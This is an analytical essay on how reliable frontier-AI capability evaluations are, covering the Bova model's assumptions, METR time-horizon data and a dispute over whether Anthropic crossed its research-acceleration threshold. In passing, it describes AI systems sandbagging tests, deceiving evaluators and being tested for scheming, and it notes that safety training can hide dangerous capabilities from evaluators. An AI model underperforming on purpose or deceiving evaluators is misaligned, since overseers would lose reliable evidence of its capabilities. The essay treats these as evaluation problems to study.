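Developers can limit testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Their safety frameworks also leave room for competitive pressure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve of these in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification.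 Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry.

However, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, despite strong competition. Anthropic's switch to less frequent but more thorough testing is harder to classify.

None of these findings compares testing time under stronger and weaker competition. Evaluators may get little time with a model because of competition, or because the developer worries about leaks or finishes the model late. If developers published how many days and staff hours they spent testing each model, researchers could check whether testing gets shorter when a rival's release is near.

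Researchers can also test the race models' predictions in the laboratory. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* describes a project, begun in 2023, in which people earn real rewards for their decisions in a simulated AI race. The experiments could show whether people cut corners as the models predict, and whether penalties or safety agreements stop them. They could not show how much a real AI company would cut from its testing budget.

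## Do real evaluations behave as the model assumes?

Bova and colleagues admit that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. It matters little if the scale of danger is uneven, but a blind spot shared by many tests can make a nearly perfect suite unreliable.

### One scale of danger

The model combines all dangers into a single scale, but companies such as OpenAI set separate thresholds for different kinds of danger. On a single scale, a high result in cybersecurity would raise the danger estimate and could hide that nobody had tested much in biology.

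Evaluators could apply the model separately to each kind of danger, but the chance of missing at least one threshold crossing rises with each kind added. The weak suite from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, misses 8% of crossings. If systems cross thresholds in three areas and a separate weak suite covers each, the chance of missing at least one crossing is 23%. Separate models also leave out combinations of capabilities, and Bova and colleagues concede that the greatest risks come from systems with several dangerous capabilities at once, such as long-term planning and colluding with other AI systems. They leave a model of several related estimates to future work.

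Recent results suggest that different abilities don't advance together. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

Even a scale for software tasks alone can be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, ranked by how long the tasks take people. AI systems progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

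The model still works when the scale is uneven in this way. Stretching part of the scale lowers the sensitivity per unit in proportion, so the miss probability stays the same, although the bias and the overshoot change. Dangers with no consistent order would be a more serious problem. If some systems pass the test at level 7 but lack the abilities at level 4, the highest test a system has passed is little evidence of what else it can do.

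### False alarms

The danger estimate depends only on the highest detection, so one false alarm can make it far too high. Suppose tests above a system's true level raise false alarms at a rate of 0.05 per unit of danger, a tenth of the weak suite's sensitivity. If the threshold is 5 and the scale ends at 10, a system below the threshold has a 22% chance (1 − exp(−0.25)) of appearing to have crossed it.

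Repeated testing reduces misses but increases false alarms. If evaluators ran five independent rounds of tests before systems reached the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from 22% for a single round to 71%. Evaluators could instead wait for two detections above the threshold before acting. In a single round, this would cut false alarms to under 3%, but the weak suite would then miss 29% of crossings instead of 8%.

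Bova and colleagues do not examine this trade-off, though they accept that allowing for false alarms would complicate the formula. Their advice to test more is incomplete because extra tests in the model cost money but can never cause a false alarm.

### Tests that fail together

The formula requires tests at different levels to fail independently. But if evaluators use the same scaffold for all their tests, a poor scaffold will weaken the tests at every level.

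Suppose the weak suite is equally likely to work well, with a sensitivity of 0.9, or badly, with a sensitivity of 0.1. Its average sensitivity is still 0.5, but it now misses 31% of crossings instead of 8%. The relative increase is even larger for the strong suite, which has a sensitivity of 2. If its sensitivity is instead equally likely to be 3.6 or 0.4, it misses 7% of crossings instead of under 0.01%. Dividing the strong suite between two teams whose methods succeed or fail independently would halve this to about 3% without adding tests. Tests could also fail together if a system deliberately underperformed on many of them at once.

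Bova and colleagues also assume that results stay valid as long as the tests stay the same. This is probably true when a system succeeds at a test, provided that later systems keep the ability. Failures are less likely to stay valid, because evaluators learn how to get better performance from a system, as Google's researchers did with GPT-4 Turbo. The model allows evaluators to add new tests, but it treats the new results as independent of the old ones, which is doubtful if the same people build both sets of tests.

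### Sensitivity that changes as systems improve

In the model, a test at level 5 is equally likely to detect danger in a system that has just reached level 5 and in one that has reached level 9. A real test would probably be more likely to detect it in the more capable system. Bova and colleagues suggest a more complicated pattern for skills such as deception. A system just starting to acquire the skill may show it only in a few favourable settings, so evaluators have to search widely. Once the system can use the skill in many settings, they can find it more easily. Detection may become harder again if the system can deceive its evaluators.

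Bova, Di Stefano and Han also expect existing tests to become less useful over time, partly because developers train models not to behave in ways that look dangerous. This training may leave similar capabilities in place but make them harder to detect, so estimates could fall while danger rises. For example, suppose a suite's sensitivity drops from 2 to 0.2 while systems progress from level 5 to level 8. If evaluators run all the tests again, their average estimate falls from 4.5 to 4.0. The original model assumes that the estimate never decreases, so anyone who applies it to an ageing set of tests could miss one of the researchers' main concerns.

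### Why the authors could not measure test sensitivity

Evaluators need to know r(y) to apply the model, but Bova and colleagues could not work it out from the Apollo Research and METR evaluations they examined. Apollo Research tested leading models for scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals through deception, and reported the percentage of responses that showed scheming in each of six groups of tasks. METR tested o1 on 50 groups of tasks related to autonomous research, and on a harder set of machine-learning tasks that gave partial credit for reaching milestones.

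These results depend on both the model's ability and the quality of the test. A model that passes 30% of a set of tasks may be able to do only those, or it may be able to do them all and have failed most because of a poor scaffold. Sensitivity measures only how well the test detects an ability the model has. METR's standard errors don't help distinguish limited ability from a poor scaffold, because they measure how much the score might have varied with a different selection of similar tasks.

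Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a detection. Suppose an AI model has a 5% chance of succeeding at each of 20 independent tasks that cover one unit of danger. If one success counts as a detection, the suite has a 64% chance of detecting the danger, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1. If evaluators require success on half the tasks, the sensitivity is practically zero.

Bova and colleagues give three reasons for leaving a case study to later work. First, evaluators usually combine several test suites into an overall indicator, and a sensitivity that changes in steps is unlikely to describe that indicator well. Second, false alarms are plausible, and the rate of missed abilities may change as systems improve. Third, evaluators would need separate experiments to find out how accurate each test is. For example, they could run a test on models whose abilities are already known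 from later, more thorough work. This would measure the sensitivity for past levels of danger, but not for the levels above the threshold, which matter most for the miss probability.

### A second model, built on real data

In the 2025 follow-up, Bova avoided the problem by replacing danger with task difficulty, for which METR had data. METR gives AI systems tasks that people have also done, and measures difficulty by how long the people took. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that shows how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

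Bova projected these curves every three months from 2025 to 2030, using METR's trend at the time, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. Running an AI system on a task cost roughly twice as much when the task was twice as long. A full evaluation had to include tasks ranging from those the system would pass 90% of the time to those it would pass 10% of the time. If evaluators were short of money, they dropped the longest tasks first.

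The threshold was a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or 291 hours. Bova describes this as roughly two weeks, which is about right if the work continues day and night, but it is more than seven 40-hour weeks of work.

Bova then simulated many evaluations and compared two ways of deciding whether a system had crossed the threshold. One, meant to represent current practice, was a weighted score that added up success rates and gave harder tasks more weight. The other was METR's method of fitting a logistic curve. With tight budgets, the weighted score detected the crossing late and often failed to detect it by 2030. The logistic fit did not lag in this way, even after large budget cuts.

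This is partly because the longest tasks use most of the money. If a full evaluation covers seven doublings of task length, half the budget is enough for the easiest six. A tenth of the budget still pays for the easiest 3.8, which include tasks that the system passes half the time, so the logistic fit can estimate the time horizon from them. Removing the longest tasks lowers the weighted score even though the system is just as capable, and Bova kept the threshold score the same. Evaluators could avoid much of the lag by working out what a system at the threshold would score on the shorter test.

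The comparison also favours the logistic fit because Bova generated the simulated results from logistic curves, the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real results are less regular. Bova found that the steepness of the curves varied considerably between models but used the average for all of them. Fithian found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, which a logistic curve based on task length would not capture. Evaluators who tested only short tasks and extrapolated to long ones could therefore be wrong without knowing it.

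The follow-up drops some of the first model's doubtful assumptions. Evaluators draw new tasks each time, so old failures don't persist, and more capable systems are more likely to pass a given task. The estimate can also be too high, so false alarms are possible. But Bova still uses one scale and assumes that evaluators bring out everything a system can do, and lists both problems as subjects for further work.

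### Keeping up with longer tasks

Progress has been much faster than the trend Bova used. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, for METR) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

If the cost of a task still doubles when its length doubles, evaluators who want to keep the same coverage need to spend about 10 times as much each year as the year before, compared with 3.3 times at the old rate. (Bova did not calculate these figures, which follow from 2^(12/3.6) and 2^(12/7).) The figures leave out any fall in the price of computing power, which would reduce the increase, and the cost of paying skilled people to do the tasks for comparison, which also rises with task length.

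Models at 27 hours need about 3.4 more doublings to reach Bova's threshold. A full evaluation at that threshold would cost about 11 times as much as one today, regardless of the pace of progress. Evaluators would have two years to find the money at the old rate of progress, but only one year at the new rate.

The date of the crossing would be uncertain even with enough money. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human completion times, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would shift the date by about four months in either direction.

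Whether METR's tasks represent real work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Even if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean they reached the same threshold a year and a half apart. The choice of tasks could therefore matter more than how the results are analysed.

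### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In autumn 2026 there was a dispute about a real threshold that Anthropic had set for AI-driven acceleration of its research. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline pace, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

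In August, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was still less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

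METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. It estimated that capabilities had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

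In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had just said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

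Some of this resembles the detection lag in the Bova, Di Stefano and Han model. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. If it crossed the threshold by July 15, its announcement came at least 118 days late. Measuring a rate of progress also involves an unavoidable delay. If progress suddenly doubled in speed, the average rate over the preceding 12 months would be only 1.5 times the old rate after six months, and would take a full year to double.

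However, most of the disagreement was about measurement. METR and Anthropic both had access to the private data, and the central estimates were so close to 2 that the answer depended on the baseline, the choice of models and how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. Such a dispute cannot arise in the first model, which assumes that there is a definite true level and that tests can only underestimate it, whereas an estimate of acceleration can be too high or too low. Because Anthropic decided to count expected progress, it could also announce a crossing before it happened, which is impossible in the first model but reasonable for a company that wants time to prepare.

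### Showing that an ability is absent

A company that wants to release a model needs some assurance that the model is below the threshold, and a lower bound can't provide this. Bova and colleagues suggest that a minor variation of their approach would give an upper bound. The mathematics is simple if evaluators know the sensitivity of their tests. With 95% confidence, the true level is no higher than the point where the total sensitivity above the danger estimate reaches 3, since exp(−3) is about 5%.

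For the strong suite, the upper 95% confidence limit is 1.5 units above the estimate, so evaluators can rule out a crossing at level 5 if the estimate is below 3.5. For the weak suite, the limit is 6 units above the estimate, so evaluators could not rule out a crossing at level 5 even if a system failed every test.

Evaluators don't know how sensitive their tests are. If they believe the sensitivity is 2 when it is really 0.5, their upper bound will be correct only 53% of the time instead of 95%. A mistake about sensitivity is less harmful for a lower bound, because a detected ability is still there however insensitive the tests are.

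Repeating the same test gives only limited reassurance. If a model fails a task in 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate was below 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who could try 100 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a result based on 300 failures would apply only to the tools and instructions that the evaluators used.

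Companies therefore have to combine test results with other evidence, and outsiders may not find that evidence convincing. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's weaker models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used Opus 4.6. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

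METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on further evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Such reports can be informative because far more people use a released model than test it beforehand, but they come too late to help a company decide whether to release the model.
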